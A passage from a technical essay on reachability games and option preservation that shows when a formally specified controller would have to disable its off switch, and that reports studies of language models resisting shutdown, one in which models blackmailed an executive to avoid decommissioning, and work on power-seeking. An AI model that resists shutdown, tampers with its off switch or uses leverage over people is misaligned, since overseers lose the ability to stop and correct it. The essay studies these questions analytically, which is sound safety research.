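Bose and colleagues show that the problem is still easy if every target is a single state. If the controller cannot force a visit from *t₁* to *t₂* or from *t₂* to *t₁*, the environment can wait until the play reaches one of these targets and then keep it away from the other forever, so the controller cannot win from any state. L and R are such a pair in the original graph. If no such pair exists, the targets' winning regions are nested, and the controller wins from every state in their intersection by visiting the targets in order from the smallest winning region to the largest. With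 an arrow from L back to *p*, this order is L and then R.

When targets contain several states, the controller can choose which state to reach in each target, but a choice that works for one target may prevent it from reaching another. Bose and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete even if every target has exactly three states and the graph has no loops except the one at a final absorbing state. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them.

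The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into games. Such a formula states that for every value of one variable there is a value of another, and so on, that makes a list of clauses true. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions such as "*x* is true" or "*y* is false". The game works through the variables in order:

1. At each variable, a player moves to a state for "true" or a state for "false". The controller chooses if the formula says "there is", and the environment chooses if it says "for every".
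2. Each clause becomes a target that contains the states for its three conditions.
3. After the last variable, the play stops in an absorbing state.

A play assigns a value to every variable, and it visits all the targets exactly when that assignment satisfies all the clauses. The controller therefore wins exactly when the formula is true.

A smaller example shows that the order of choices matters. Suppose one clause requires at least one of *x* and *y* to be true, and another requires at least one to be false. If the environment picks *x* first, the controller picks the opposite value for *y* and visits both targets. If the controller picks first, the environment copies its choice, and the play misses one target.

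Only targets with more than one state make the problem hard. With *j* such targets, Bose and colleagues' algorithm takes time proportional to the product of 2ʲ, the number of arrows and the number of single-state targets. Ten such targets therefore multiply the running time by about a thousand, however many single-state targets there are.

The complexity is open for targets with at most two states. The reduction does not settle it, because quantified formulas with only two conditions per clause are easy to evaluate.

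### How much the controller must remember

With a single target, the controller needs no memory. With *k* targets, it may have to remember which ones it has already visited. There are 2ᵏ possible sets of visited targets, but the controller has won once it has visited them all, so if it can win, it can do so with 2ᵏ − 1 memory states.

Bose and colleagues describe a game in which the controller needs a lot of memory to win. The environment repeatedly picks a number *i* from 1 to *k*, and the controller can either visit target *i* and let the game continue, or visit every target except *i* and end the game. The controller wins by continuing the first time it sees a number and stopping the second time. If it stopped the first time, it would miss that target, and if it never stopped, the environment could repeat the same number forever. It must therefore remember exactly which numbers have come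 up, which takes at least 1,023 memory states with ten targets and more than a million with twenty.

The environment may also need memory, although less than the controller. With ten targets, it never needs more than 252 memory states, but some games require that many. When each target has at most two states, the memory the controller needs can still grow exponentially, but Bose and colleagues found no game in which the environment needs more than four memory states. It is unknown whether four are always enough.

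### As many goals as possible

If the controller can't guarantee reaching all the targets, it may still guarantee reaching some of them. How many it can guarantee depends on whether it must choose them in advance.

In an example from Bose and colleagues, the controller first chooses between two states. The first is a target, but the play visits no other targets after it. From the second, the environment chooses which of four other targets the play visits, but it must allow at least two. To maximise the number of targets visited, the controller chooses the second state, which guarantees two. If it must specify its targets in advance, it can guarantee only one, the first state, because the environment can avoid any particular one of the other four.

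To be ready for an unknown demand, the controller must be able to guarantee each possible goal individually. A state can lie outside the winning regions of both L and R even though the play is certain to visit L or R, because the environment decides which. From such a state, the controller may not be able to reach the goal that is demanded.

Having to name the targets reduces what the controller can achieve but makes the computation easier. If each target is a single state, we can draw a graph with an arrow from one target to another whenever the controller can force a visit to the second from the first. The best promise is then the path that visits the most targets, which can be found in polynomial time. If targets can contain more than one state, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

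Without naming, the problem is coNP-hard even for single-state targets, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Bose and colleagues show this with a game on a network of rooms joined by corridors. The controller repeatedly picks a corridor, and the environment chooses which of its two end rooms the play visits next. The environment wants the play to visit as few different rooms as possible, so it looks for a small set of rooms that includes an end of every corridor. Finding the smallest such set is minimum vertex cover, a well-known NP-complete problem. With targets of two states, maximising the number of targets visited is already PSPACE-complete.

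### Demands that keep coming

Suppose that people can demand any goal at any time and never stop. A controller that visits every target infinitely often answers every demand. It also has to be able to do this, because someone might renew the demand for every goal at every step. The requirement is therefore equivalent to a generalised Büchi goal, which asks the play to visit each of several targets infinitely often. Its winning region is

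ν*Y*. ⋂ᵢ μ*X*. (*Tᵢ* ∩ CPre(*Y*)) ∪ CPre(*X*)

The inner part collects the states from which the controller can force a visit to a state in *Tᵢ* from which it can force the next state to lie in *Y*. The outer part keeps only the states where this is possible for every target, then repeats the computation with this smaller set as *Y*. In the original graph, the first round leaves *p* and *q*. In the second round, no goal state has an arrow back to *p* or *q*, so no states remain.

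Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2016), in *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games*, describe a basic algorithm that does the same by deletion:

1. Compute the attractor of each target in the current graph.
2. If some states lie outside one of these attractors, delete them, together with every state from which the environment can force a visit to them.
3. Start again with the remaining graph, and stop when every remaining state lies in every attractor.

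The controller then wins by heading for *T₁*, then *T₂* and so on up to *Tₖ*, and starting again. It only has to remember which target is next, so *k* memory states are enough.

With *n* states and *m* arrows, the basic algorithm takes time proportional to at most *k* · *n* · *m*, and the paper's improved version takes time proportional to *k* · *n*². So it's easier to decide whether the controller can keep visiting every target forever than whether it can visit each of them once. A controller that has to keep returning must always keep every target within reach, so it can visit them in any fixed order. If it needs to visit each target only once, it may make moves it can't reverse, and an algorithm has to work out which of those moves keep the unvisited targets within reach.

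Chatterjee and colleagues also give evidence that the improved algorithm is close to optimal on graphs with many arrows. A substantially faster one would yield a faster way to multiply matrices of zeros and ones without the algebraic shortcuts of fast matrix multiplication, and they assume that no such way exists. Under that assumption, repeated demands also take longer to analyze against an opponent than against chance. On a dense graph with about as many targets as states, solving a game takes time close to *n*³, while solving a Markov decision process takes only about *n*².

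Demands often depend on which states the play visits instead of arriving freely. A request-response game has *k* pairs of state sets, each made up of a request set and a response set. Every visit to a request set must be followed, immediately or later, by a visit to the response set of the same pair. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2011) prove in *The complexity of request-response games* that deciding who wins is EXPTIME-complete, and PSPACE-complete on graphs without loops.

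These games are harder because answering one request can trigger others. Horn, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Strategy Synthesis for Request-Response Games*, give an example with a hub and *k* exits. All *k* requests are open at the start. Exit *j* answers request *j*, and the environment then has two choices:

- It can send the play back to the hub and reopen all the requests with numbers below *j*.
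- It can end the game in a state that answers all the requests with numbers above *j* but none below it.

The controller therefore loses if it takes exit *j* while a lower-numbered request is open. On each visit to the hub, it has to answer the lowest-numbered open request, and the open requests behave like the digits of a binary counter. With four requests, the controller first answers request 4 on its eighth visit and needs 15 visits to clear them all. (Horn and colleagues give 15 as the number of visits for request 4 itself.) With twenty requests, clearing them all takes more than a million visits.

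A customer cares how long an answer takes as well as whether it comes. Horn and colleagues score a strategy by its long-run average penalty, where the penalty for an open request grows with every step of waiting. They prove that a best strategy always exists, needs only finite memory, and can be computed. If the penalty is constant instead, there may be no best strategy with finite memory. In their example, the controller must go round a high-penalty loop infinitely often to answer one of the requests, but it can always lower its average penalty by going round less often.

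### Goals added after deployment

A new task may also arrive while the controller is working on an old one. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for goals written in LTLf, a logic for multi-step tasks that must eventually end, such as "visit the archive and afterwards the kitchen". When a new goal arrives, the controller drops its current strategy and looks for one that achieves both goals. The new goal is evaluated from the moment it arrives, but the old goal is still evaluated from the beginning, so a robot that has already visited the archive only has to visit the kitchen to complete it.

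The method translates each goal into an automaton, a machine whose current state records how much of the goal the controller has completed. It then combines the automata into one game graph and solves an ordinary reachability game on it. The translation takes the most computation because an automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although the paper reports that such growth is rare in practice. To avoid repeating translations, the controller can store the automata of its old goals and update their states as it moves, so that only the new goal needs translating. Strategy templates, which attach conditions to individual arrows, are another way to add goals without starting over.

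These methods check whether a new goal is compatible with the old ones only when the new goal arrives. Suppose the robot at *p* first has to enter either room, and picks L. If someone then asks for R, the algorithm correctly detects a conflict, but the robot has been unable to reach R since it entered L. De Giacomo and colleagues leave open whether the robot should then refuse the new goal or give up an old one.

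Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, show how to avoid such losses if the designer can list in advance what might be wanted. A duty is a task that the robot must complete. A right is a task that it may choose to complete as well, and that must remain possible throughout the work on the duty. The algorithm has two steps:

1. Compute the winning region for achieving the duty and the right together.
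2. Find a strategy that achieves the duty without ever leaving that region.

In the example, the duty is to enter a room and the right is to enter R. The region from the first step consists of *p*, *q* and R, so the robot must choose R even if nobody asks for it. The second step includes a progress requirement, so the robot can't satisfy the duty by waiting at *p* forever.

Zhu and De Giacomo give the example of a cleaning robot in a circular hallway with a charging station near the entrance. The robot can reach room A in either direction, but only one route passes the station and leaves enough battery to get back to it. If the robot has a right to charge, it must not take the other route. If someone later asks it to clean room B too, it refuses the new duty because cleaning B would use up the remaining charge. The right in this example belongs to the robot, but the same computation could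 protect an option for its user, such as a second delivery that the user might request.

The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete with or without an added right. The computation also produces most of what the robot needs to exercise the right later, so the robot can switch at any point without solving a new game.

### Preference for flexibility

Decision theory also studies choices made before a person knows what they will want. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps considered a person who first picks a menu and later picks one item from it. Someone booking a restaurant for tomorrow may not know what they will want to eat, so they may prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only fish or only steak.

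Kreps showed that two conditions on a person's ranking of menus are enough to explain it by uncertainty about future tastes, given finitely many possible items:

- A larger menu is never worse than a smaller one that it contains.
- If adding certain items to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a larger menu that contains it brings no gain either.

A person whose ranking meets these conditions acts as if each menu *M* had the value

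*V*(*M*) = Σₛ max *U*(*z*, *s*)

where the sum runs over possible future tastes *s*, and the maximum over the items *z* on the menu. Each taste contributes the value of the best item under that taste.

For a controller, we can treat the goals achievable from a state as the menu and the future demand as the taste. Suppose the demand will be L with probability 0.9 and R with probability 0.1, and that meeting it is worth 1. The menu is worth 1 at *p*, 0.9 at L and 0.1 at R, so if nothing else matters, the robot should wait at *p*.

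But the robot would give up this preference for a large enough gain. If already being in the right room when the call comes adds 0.2, going to L early is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so a robot that maximises expected value enters L and gives up R. A robot that must guarantee any demanded goal can't do this, however unlikely a call for R is. An option that no future demand would require adds nothing to the value of a menu, so neither robot has a reason to preserve it.

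### When no state keeps every goal open

The intersection of the winning regions may be empty. If we remove *p* and *q* from the original graph, only the two locked rooms remain, and each is winning only for its own goal. A requirement to keep both goals open then forbids nothing, as with the single goal in the office without stairs against an adversary. The requirement also forbids nothing if the intersection is not empty but does not contain the robot's current state.

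The intersection can also contain states while the largest invariant set inside it is empty. Without *p*, the intersection in the original graph would be {*q*}, and the robot would have to enter a room before the call came. No strategy could keep both goals achievable, but people could still get what they wanted by calling before the robot left *q*. The rounds of the computation show how early the call would have to come from each state.

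If an earlier call is impossible, the designer can drop goals from the list. When goals only have to be open now, the best list for a given state is every goal whose winning region includes that state. When goals must stay open, the designer may have to choose between them. From *q*, the robot can keep L open by entering L or keep R open by entering R, and nothing in the graph favors either. The designer could rank the goals by importance and add them one at a time, skipping any that would put the starting state outside the invariant set. If the demands have known probabilities, the designer could instead use Kreps's formula to choose.

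With a weaker guarantee, the designer may not have to drop any goals. In the office without stairs, the goal's winning region grew when chance, rather than an adversary, controlled the door, and larger regions may overlap where smaller ones did not. If even the almost-sure regions do not overlap, the designer can require only that the robot reach each goal with at least a given probability. The robot must then divide its permitted risk among goals that may never be demanded.

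## Off switches and other agents who can block the goal

Some states put every goal at risk. If the supervisor switches the office robot off in the corridor, the robot can't reach its goal or any other room. So far we have treated the supervisor, like the sticky door, as part of the environment. We can use the same approach to work out when a controller has to avoid people who can stop it to reach its goal, and when it has to take that power away from them.

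### Blocking states

A state is blocking if the controller has not yet reached its target and another agent can move the play to a dead end whatever the controller does. The corridor is a blocking state because the supervisor can move the play to "off". A customer who can cancel an order or a rival who can buy the last spare part also creates blocking states.

The sure winning region contains no blocking states, because the other person might block the goal. If they do so with any positive probability, the state is also outside the almost-sure winning region. A controller that starts in its winning region must therefore avoid blocking states until it reaches the target.

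This argument requires only that the controller has not yet reached the target and cannot reach it from the dead end. The corridor is therefore forbidden whether the robot is heading for the archive or the kitchen, as long as some other route is guaranteed to get it there.

The stop must also be permanent. Suppose that each morning the robot is off, a colleague has a 1% chance of restarting it in the hall. "Off" is then no longer a dead end under the random model, so a robot that must succeed with probability one may use the corridor. Against an adversary the corridor is still forbidden, because the colleague might never restart the robot.

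*Human Control* (2023) also models the human as part of the environment instead of as a second player. Its agent first makes a decision that can affect whether the human asks for a shutdown, then decides whether to obey. In the office, the supervisor's switch turns the robot off directly, so the robot has no request to obey. Language models usually receive a request to stop, which they can ignore.

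### When the robot has to disable the switch

Suppose the robot can disable the switch while it is in the hall. This takes one move and always works, and the corridor then leads only to the goal. Disabling the switch never takes the robot out of its winning region, because it only removes an arrow to a dead end. A goal that does not mention the switch therefore never forbids disabling it. Whether the robot has to do so depends on the open routes and the environment:

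| Open routes | Adversarial | Random | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, with or without others | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Door and corridor | Required if the door keeps sticking | Permitted | Permitted |
| Corridor only | Required | Required | Permitted |
| Door only | No help | Permitted | Permitted |

"Permitted" means that the robot can win with or without disabling the switch. "No help" means that it cannot guarantee the goal either way.

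With the stairs open, the robot never needs to disable the switch, but it may do so anyway. Suppose all three routes are open, chance controls the door and the corridor, and the robot picks at random among its allowed moves in the hall: taking the stairs, trying the door and disabling the switch. It disables the switch in 40% of runs. If every move carried a small penalty, the robot would take the stairs and leave the switch alone.

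In the second row, the option of disabling the switch creates a constraint on the robot when it faces an adversary. The robot could not guarantee the goal from the hall without this option, so it had no forbidden moves. Now that it can disable the switch, the hall is in the winning region, and entering the corridor while the switch still works is forbidden. The robot may try the door first, but it must eventually stop trying and disable the switch.

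If only the corridor is open and the supervisor uses the switch half the time, disabling the switch raises the robot's probability of success from ½ to 1. The table would be the same if the supervisor used the switch once in a billion trips. A cooperative supervisor never uses the switch, so the robot gains nothing by disabling it.

These results assume that disabling the switch is safe. If the supervisor might notice the attempt and switch the robot off, disabling becomes forbidden wherever the adversarial and random columns listed it as permitted. Where they listed it as required, the robot can no longer guarantee the goal.

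### A switch that works everywhere

Now suppose the supervisor can switch the robot off by radio during any move between rooms. The stairs are no longer safe, but the robot can still disable the switch in the hall before the supervisor can react.

We can compute the new winning region backwards from the goal. With the switch disabled, the stairs and the corridor join the region in round 1 and the hall joins in round 2. The hall with a working switch joins in round 3, and only because the robot can disable the switch there. The stairs, door and corridor with a working switch never join. The region consists of the goal, the hall with a working switch and the states where the robot has already disabled the switch. Even with the stairs open, every winning strategy from the hall with a working switch starts by disabling it.

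If the supervisor can also interrupt the attempt to disable the switch, the hall is no longer in the winning region. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of switch. It defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. A robot with such a switch can't guarantee reaching its goal from the hall, so the requirement to guarantee it no longer forbids or demands any move there.

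A robot that maximises its probability of success may still have a reason to tamper with its off switch, even if tampering is risky. Suppose each move between rooms carries a 1% risk of being switched off. The stairs take two moves, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.9801. If an attempt to disable the switch also carries a 1% risk and otherwise works, disabling it first raises this to 0.99. If the attempt carries a 3% risk, the robot does better to leave the switch alone.

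### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the informal version of this argument famous with the remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the same passage, he concludes that machines will act to preserve themselves given "more or less any definite objective". Conitzer quotes the passage in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* and stresses the words "more or less", because a machine could have the objective of being switched off.

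Russell gave a more formal version in an online exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a small MDP in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. Russell argued that pressing the button is necessarily part of the optimal solution.

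In the office example, this conclusion holds if every route carries some risk of being switched off and pressing the button carries none. If a safe route exists, the robot does not need the button. The conclusion applies to any risk, however small, only if delay does not reduce the value of success. With only the corridor open, disabling the switch adds one move. If each move multiplies the value of success by 0.999, the robot should disable the switch only if the risk in the corridor is above one in a thousand.

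The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking humans is risky and that an all-powerful robot would have other ways to protect itself. The model can represent both points. A risky attempt may not be worth making, as with the 3% risk above. If the robot has several ways to make the corridor safe, it must use one of them, but any of them will do. A binding agreement by the supervisor to let it pass would work as well as disabling the switch, but a promise the supervisor could break would not work, because the corridor would still be a blocking state.

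The AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied that the robot's drive for self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is correct if the robot has to deliver coffee only once, but not if it has to keep delivering it forever.

LeCun also argued that designers could add safeguards to the objective. If we forbid the robot from disabling the switch and recompute its winning region, it can still guarantee the goal when the stairs are open and the switch works only in the corridor. When only the corridor is open, the robot loses that guarantee against an adversary or chance.

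Unlike a prohibition, a penalty for disabling the off switch stops deterring the robot once the goal is valuable enough. Suppose the robot gets through the corridor half the time with the switch working and every time with it disabled, and disabling it carries a 10-point penalty. If reaching the goal is worth 15 points, the robot expects 7.5 points with the switch working and 5 with it disabled, so it leaves the switch alone. If the goal is worth 30 points, it expects 15 and 20, so it disables the switch. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reports a general result by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty on an ordinary utility scale can make disobeying a shutdown command always unacceptable, so the command has to take strict priority over every other objective.

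*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem, proved by Elliott Thornley, about when agents interfere with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably make a press less likely. One condition is that the agent is indifferent to the act of manipulating the button. A controller with a reachability goal automatically meets this condition because its goal depends only on whether it reaches the target.

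The formal argument also assumes that the target is fixed and correct. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that the human power to override an agent hinders almost any settled goal, and similarly assumes that the agent sees no corrective value in being overridden. Even then, the agent has an incentive to act only if some available action reduces this hindrance with acceptable downsides. If the supervisor switches the robot off because it is heading for the wrong room, the intervention is useful information about what people want, but a model with a fixed target cannot represent this.

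The argument also does not predict what a real agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what would help an agent achieve a goal from what the agent will pursue. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, because other things matter to Thorstad too. Similarly, the table describes what a strategy must do to guarantee one goal, and a machine with several goals may accept a lower chance of achieving that one.

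### Language models told to stop

Several experiments have tested whether language models accept being stopped during a task. They can show whether a model behaves like a controller that must finish its task, but they cannot confirm or refute the formal result, which follows from its definitions. A direct test of that behavior would vary whether the model had a route on which nobody could stop it, which none of the following studies did.

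In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. This resembles the office with only the corridor open, because the normal way to finish the task led through the shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

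Explicit instructions made a large difference. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the instructions added that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Perez reports that most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

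A team at Google DeepMind proposed that the models resisted because their instructions did not make clear whether solving the problems or accepting shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the team clarified the instructions and explained how to comply. It did not return when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced. The models always complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the task.

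The formal argument would predict this last result, since the implied constraint ends once the target is reached. The result also fits the team's explanation, because the instructions no longer conflict once the task is complete. The effect of clearer instructions does not distinguish between the two explanations either. An instruction that puts shutdown first changes what counts as success, so a model that follows it may still be pursuing its goal. Thorstad adds that the original study used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that only Grok 4 resisted often once the models were told to comply.

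An experiment by Anthropic came closer to testing whether models try to prevent a shutdown. According to Perez, five leading models in a simulated company learned that they faced decommissioning and blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. Perez cautions that such dilemmas are stylised, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how common this behaviour is in real use. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least common motives for misbehaviour, at roughly 16%.

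Some resistance to shutdown may be unrelated to finishing a task. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested the models might be imitating patterns in human data or avoiding perceived harm to other agents.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to stop partway through a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini continued in all 40 trials. They acknowledged the request every time it appeared in the conversation but still finished the check, and they never acknowledged it when it appeared in a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials in a repeat of the command-output test. The two OpenAI models are old by 2026 standards, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

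*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026), a larger study of newer models, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software tasks. It ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six kinds of request at different points in each recording. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

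These models usually complied with genuine requests that they could have refused, which a controller that had to finish its task would never do. When they did not comply, the stated reason was that the task came first in 12% to 26% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Some models also continued after confirming that the request was genuine.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without signatures. On Terminal-Bench 2, the rates of non-compliance were:

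| Model | With signature check | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Ignoring an unsigned request can be sensible, because the request may be forged. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 trials, while Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none. So the higher rates without signatures do not by themselves show that a model was protecting its task.

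These tests measured whether models obeyed a request after it arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would appear fully compliant. The formal argument is mainly about such earlier moves, made while the controller can still avoid the corridor or disable the switch.

An operator can also stop an agent without relying on its cooperation. Munirathinam added a program that watched for the stop signal and ended the agent's control loop as soon as the signal appeared. It stopped six models in all 120 trials, whereas the same models stopped on their own in only 23% of trials. The program works like the supervisor's radio switch, but an agent that could run commands outside the loop could keep acting after the loop ended.

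## How closely the constraint matches option preservation and power-seeking

A robot that stays out of the corridor, or disables the switch first, keeps one goal within reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others make a much broader claim, known as instrumental convergence. They argue that some means, such as staying alive, gathering resources and keeping options open, help with so many final goals that most capable agents would pursue them. Many writers now group these means as power. To compare this claim with the implied constraint, we need a definition of power that fits game graphs.

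### Power as a family of targets

For each state *s*, let *F*(*s*) be the family of all targets that the controller can force a visit to from *s*. We call *s* at least as powerful as *t* if *F*(*s*) includes *F*(*t*). In the office with stairs, against an adversary, the families are:

| State | The robot can force a visit to any target that contains |
|---|---|
| Hall | Hall, stairs, door, corridor or goal |
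| Stairs | Stairs or goal |
| Door | Door or goal |
| Corridor | Corridor, or both goal and off |
| Goal | Goal |
| Off | Off |

The hall is at least as powerful as every other state except "off". From the hall, the robot cannot guarantee that it will be switched off, because the supervisor may let it through. "Off" therefore has a target that the hall lacks, and neither state ranks above the other. If the robot could switch itself off in the hall, the hall would rank above "off" too.

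A state *s* is at least as powerful as a state *t* exactly when the controller can force its way from *s* to *t*. A play starting in *t* has already visited *t*, so *F*(*t*) contains the target {*t*}. If *F*(*s*) includes *F*(*t*), it also contains {*t*}, so the controller can force a visit to *t* from *s*. Conversely, if the controller can force its way from *s* to *t*, it can go there first and then do anything it could have done from *t*.

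The controller's own moves therefore never add to its power. If it can move from *s* to *t*, every target available from *t* was already available from *s*. Disabling the switch gives the robot no new targets, because from the hall it could already disable the switch and continue. Only the environment's moves can enlarge the family, as when the door sends the robot back to the hall and its three exits. The controller can only try to lose as few options as possible or depend on a favourable move from the environment.

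### Ranking situations by their lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines power for an agent in a finite decision tree. The agent makes some of the moves, chance makes the others, and every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which gives every outcome a probability. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney considers four meanings of "wider".

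Tarsney then asks which of two situations an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its final goals. The agent maximises expected utility. Its utilities come from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences in advance, and gives probability zero to complete indifference. A ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability one.

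| Relation | One situation has more power if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the other's lotteries and more | Strict |
| Interiority | The other's lotteries all lie strictly inside its range | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It offers all the other's lotteries and more, after some relabelling of the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The other's lotteries lie strictly inside its range, after some relabelling | Strict |

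Inclusion is convergent because an agent can ignore extra lotteries it dislikes and may find one it prefers. Interiority guarantees an improvement because the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

Relabelling lets us compare more situations but weakens the conclusion. Suppose an agent can either accept a fixed lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, or choose between a lottery with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, the fixed lottery becomes one of the two on offer, so the choice between two lotteries ranks higher. But the agent prefers that choice only if it likes the second outcome better than the first, which is equally likely to be true or false.

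Tarsney also proves that no ranking that compares every pair of situations can be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome has an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has an expected utility of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. We cannot predict which situation an agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

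The ranking by families of targets is also incomplete, since it does not rank the hall against "off". It is coarser than a ranking by lotteries because it ignores every probability below one. The north and south corridors lead to the goal with probabilities 0.99 and 0.90, but they guarantee the same sets of final outcomes, those containing both "goal" and "off". Tarsney's relations do not rank the corridors either, since an agent that wanted to be switched off would prefer the south one. We need to know the agent's goal to say that the north corridor is better.

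### Preserving one option or all of them

A controller that must reach *T* has to keep *T* and every larger target that contains *T* in its family until it reaches *T*. It may give up every other option, and sometimes it has to. For example, if there are two rooms whose doors lock behind a robot, and the robot must reach the first, it has to give up the second.

A controller that must be ready for any of several goals has to stay where all their winning regions overlap. Each added goal can only shrink this overlap, so the controller's behaviour comes closer to general option preservation.

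At the extreme, suppose the controller must keep every target it can force from its current state *s*. It may then move only to states whose families include *F*(*s*). These are the states from which it can force a return to *s*, so it may make only moves it can undo. The office robot in the hall has no such move, because none of the three exits guarantees a return. If it could wait in the hall, it would have to wait there forever and never run its errand.

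Strict option preservation can also protect the off switch. If the robot cannot repair a disabled switch, disabling it makes every state with a working switch unreachable. A robot required to preserve all its options would therefore not be allowed to disable the switch, although a robot with only the original goal would be. A list of possible demands protects the switch only if at least one of them requires a working switch.

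### How much a controller would risk for more power

A state is either in the winning region or not, so a controller that must win has no reason to prefer a state with a larger family to another state in the region. Tarsney shows that any agent with preferences between outcomes will gamble its present situation for one with more power, in the sense of interiority, if the probability *p* of a bad outcome is small enough. By contrast, a controller that must reach its goal surely or almost surely will never take this gamble if the bad outcome makes the goal unreachable, however small *p* is and however much power it could gain.

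Degrees of power start to matter when a robot cannot guarantee that it will reach its goal. A robot that maximises its probability of success would accept a small risk to reach a state with a higher value. Resilience rankings also place some states in the winning region above others, based on how many unexpected disturbances the controller can survive.

Tarsney thinks convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with probability one. No situation has a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so an agent with poor alternatives might take large risks to get it. A controller in its winning region would gain nothing from absolute power, because it can already guarantee the one thing it needs. A controller that has little chance of success and tries to maximise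 that chance has a much stronger incentive to seek such power.

### Whose options the controller preserves

The families describe what the controller can do, and keeping them large may take options away from other people. In a turn-based game graph, one side always has a winning strategy, so once a target is in the controller's family, the environment can no longer block it. For example, if the robot can guarantee reaching the goal through the corridor, the supervisor cannot stop it there.

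One person's power, in Tarsney's sense, need not reduce anyone else's. In Tarsney's pizza example, several friends would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Tarsney takes the other people's dispositions as given, whereas an adversarial game graph allows them any available move. In a game graph, the friends would be a cooperative environment. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to one another.

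Indifference to other people can be enough to cause a conflict. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, where an agent spends resources on actions and can gain more resources from the results. Some regions may not matter to the agent. More resources never reduce the actions available to it, so taking them from such a region never lowers its utility if it recovers what it spends. Its utility rises if its best plan elsewhere needs those resources. Under this model, the agent will trade with others only while trade brings it more than taking what they have.

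As with the off switch, a goal that doesn't mention other people's property permits the controller to take it, but requires taking it only if every winning strategy involves taking it.

### Necessary for one goal or likely for most

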